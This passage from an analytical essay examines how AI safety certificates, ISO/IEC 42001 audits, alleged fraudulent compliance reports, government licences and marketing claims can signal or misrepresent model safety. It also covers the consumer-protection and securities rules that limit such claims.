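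These experiments measure whether a label raises trust, not whether the product deserves that trust, and a developer benefits either way. If Scharowski and colleagues are right that labels work best when the stakes are high, a weak certificate could do the most harm in those cases.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in sales and marketing

The certificate AI companies now advertise most prominently is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses risks and effects on people, assigns someone to deal with them, and reviews its own performance.

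Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certificate, and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to do so. Sacra's investor research report, *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, also lists Microsoft (for Copilot), the consultancy BCG and the software company UiPath. It predicts that the standard will become the "SOC 2 for AI companies". A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's security controls, which American business customers often demand before signing a contract.

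A certificate can decide a sale. Cloud Security Alliance's *Compliance Cost Center or Growth Trigger* quotes a common view among founders that larger deals don't close without a security check, and describes how Sitoo, a retail software company, got into important sales meetings after its ISO audit. A certificate also helps the buyer, because a bank cannot inspect the procedures of 200 suppliers itself, and a supplier with no procedures would probably fail the audit.

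But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks how a company manages risk, not whether its model is safe. If the company behind Ferret, the hypothetical model that writes attack code, had assessed the danger, recorded it and appointed someone to manage it, it could earn the certificate whatever Ferret could do. Anthropic had already received its certificate when the eleven-month gap opened in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. That doesn't mean the auditor made a mistake, because nobody had asked it to try to get past the filters.

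To avoid confusion, the international rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A careful sales page would therefore say that the company has a certified management system, though a customer who reads it quickly may still remember it as saying that the model is certified.

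### Certificates without audits

The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 that promised to use AI to get companies certified in days. In January 2026, one of its founders said it had over 1,000 customers in more than 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In March, an anonymous group of writers accused Delve of selling reports without real audits.

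deepdelver, in *Delve*, describes customers adopting ready-made documents and clicking "save", with almost no work to fit them to the company. The article alleges that Delve wrote the assessments and test results in advance, which auditors are supposed to produce independently. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from an American security research firm, summarises a further charge, that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Sacra puts the number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

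These remain allegations from an anonymous source, and the reports covered information security under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, not AI safety. If the allegations are true, customers learned nothing from the certificates. A certifier that passes everyone has a strength of 1, so the probability in the earlier example would stay at 50%. Companies with good security would also suffer, because their reports would look the same as everyone else's. Sacra reports that affected customers have to get certified again, and IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may face liability.

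In an older, proven case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped its annual recheck of members more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, while telling the public that it checked them every year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. It had defended its processes as "rigorous" in 2006, the first year of that period.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which runs its own certification programme, proposes replacing occasional audits with continuous, largely automated collection of evidence. This would make it harder for companies to pass an audit once and then stop trying to meet the standard. It would be less effective against a certifier willing to approve anything, because someone must still judge the evidence and be prepared to refuse certification.

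### Government approval as a selling point

A licence carries more authority than a private certificate, so companies have an interest in mentioning it. Regulators of other products have had to limit how companies do this. Under US medical device rules, it is misleading for a manufacturer to suggest that 510(k) clearance amounts to official approval. Sellers of shares may not claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved the shares' merits, and a prospectus must state on its cover that the SEC has not approved them.

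An AI licence would need similar limits, because the public may not know what the agency tested. Since 2024 China's internet regulator has told apps to display the name and registration number of the AI model they use. Someone who sees the number can tell that the service is legal. Most of the registration tests concern the content of the model's answers, but users might think the government has also checked whether the model could help build a weapon.

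Europe's CE mark could cause a similar misunderstanding. The AI Act requires the mark on high-risk AI systems, including the many that only their providers have assessed. A job applicant who sees it on a company's hiring software could easily assume that an official had approved the software, when only the provider had.

In the United States, companies already use government testing to vouch for their products. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it said CAISI had praised its safeguards, which CAISI has not publicly confirmed. Readers therefore have to rely on a developer's account of a favourable review of its own product. If the administration let CAISI publish again, the agency could solve this by releasing a short statement of what it tested and found, and forbidding companies to describe its findings in any other terms.

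Restricting a model can be good publicity for it, because the restriction implies that the government thinks the model is powerful, even if it doubts the company's care. The commerce secretary kept foreigners from using Fable and Mythos because of what foreign intelligence services might do with them, which also signaled to potential customers that the models were valuable. Anthropic did not want the order and lost 18 days of sales from Fable.

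### What the law forbids

The main American rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. "The AI you can trust" is probably too vague to breach the rule, but "independent experts found no way around our safeguards" is a factual claim that needs evidence.

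The FTC has applied this to AI products that protect people. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv, which had exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons at school entrances. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A week later it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised, without enough evidence, that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. These claims were fairly easy to disprove. For example, anyone could test a scanner by carrying a knife through it. A claim that a model poses little risk of catastrophe would be much harder to disprove.

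Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has forbidden developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate.

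Investors can impose a larger cost. If a company sells shares to the public, buyers who lose money can sue over an important false statement in its registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This is a reason to give more weight to a developer's securities filings than to its blog posts. Anthropic announced in such a filing that it had met its research threshold.

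The European Union regulates seals more strictly, banning companies from displaying a quality mark without authorisation or falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Since September 2026 it has also banned sustainability labels that are not backed by a certification scheme or public authority. It has no comparable ban for AI safety labels, so a developer could still design its own "safe AI" badge, as long as the badge was not misleading.

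All these rules work better against a company that overstates its product's safety than against one that overstates its danger. Few customers could show that they lost money because a chatbot was less dangerous than advertised. Investors might be able to, since a claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is capable. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. But a company that honestly overestimates its model has not committed fraud, and proving that a warning was insincere is very hard.

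### Harder to fake, easier to misread

A test that an outsider runs and publishes without the developer's permission is the hardest signal to fake. No statement from a careless company could have made its model complete AISI's 32-step attack. People can still misread such a result, for instance by forgetting that the network had no defenders, but AISI stated that limit itself. However, outsiders can test what a model can do much more easily than they can test how careful its developer is.

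A company can easily fake caution by withholding a model if the delay is short or brings good publicity. The decision is more convincing when the company gives up a lot of money, says beforehand what would change its mind, and admits to a fault that makes the product less attractive. The public can also misread the decision, because people who hear that a company is holding back a dangerous model tend to conclude both that the model is powerful and that the company is responsible. After Mythos Preview, they had good evidence that the model was powerful, but much less that the company was responsible.

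How hard a certificate is to fake depends almost entirely on the certifier. BBBOnLine's seal gave visitors some information in the same years that TRUSTe's was misleading, and ordinary visitors could not easily tell which one was informative. Management certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 are the easiest to misread, even when the audit is thorough, because customers want to know about the product but the auditor examined the company.

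A licence is harder to fake than a private certificate, since only one agency can issue it and a false claim is easy to check. But if every legal product has a licence, customers can't use it to choose the safer of two models. They learn only that both met the minimum, and they may take less care because they think the government has done the checking. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing with each licence a list of the dangers it did not test for.
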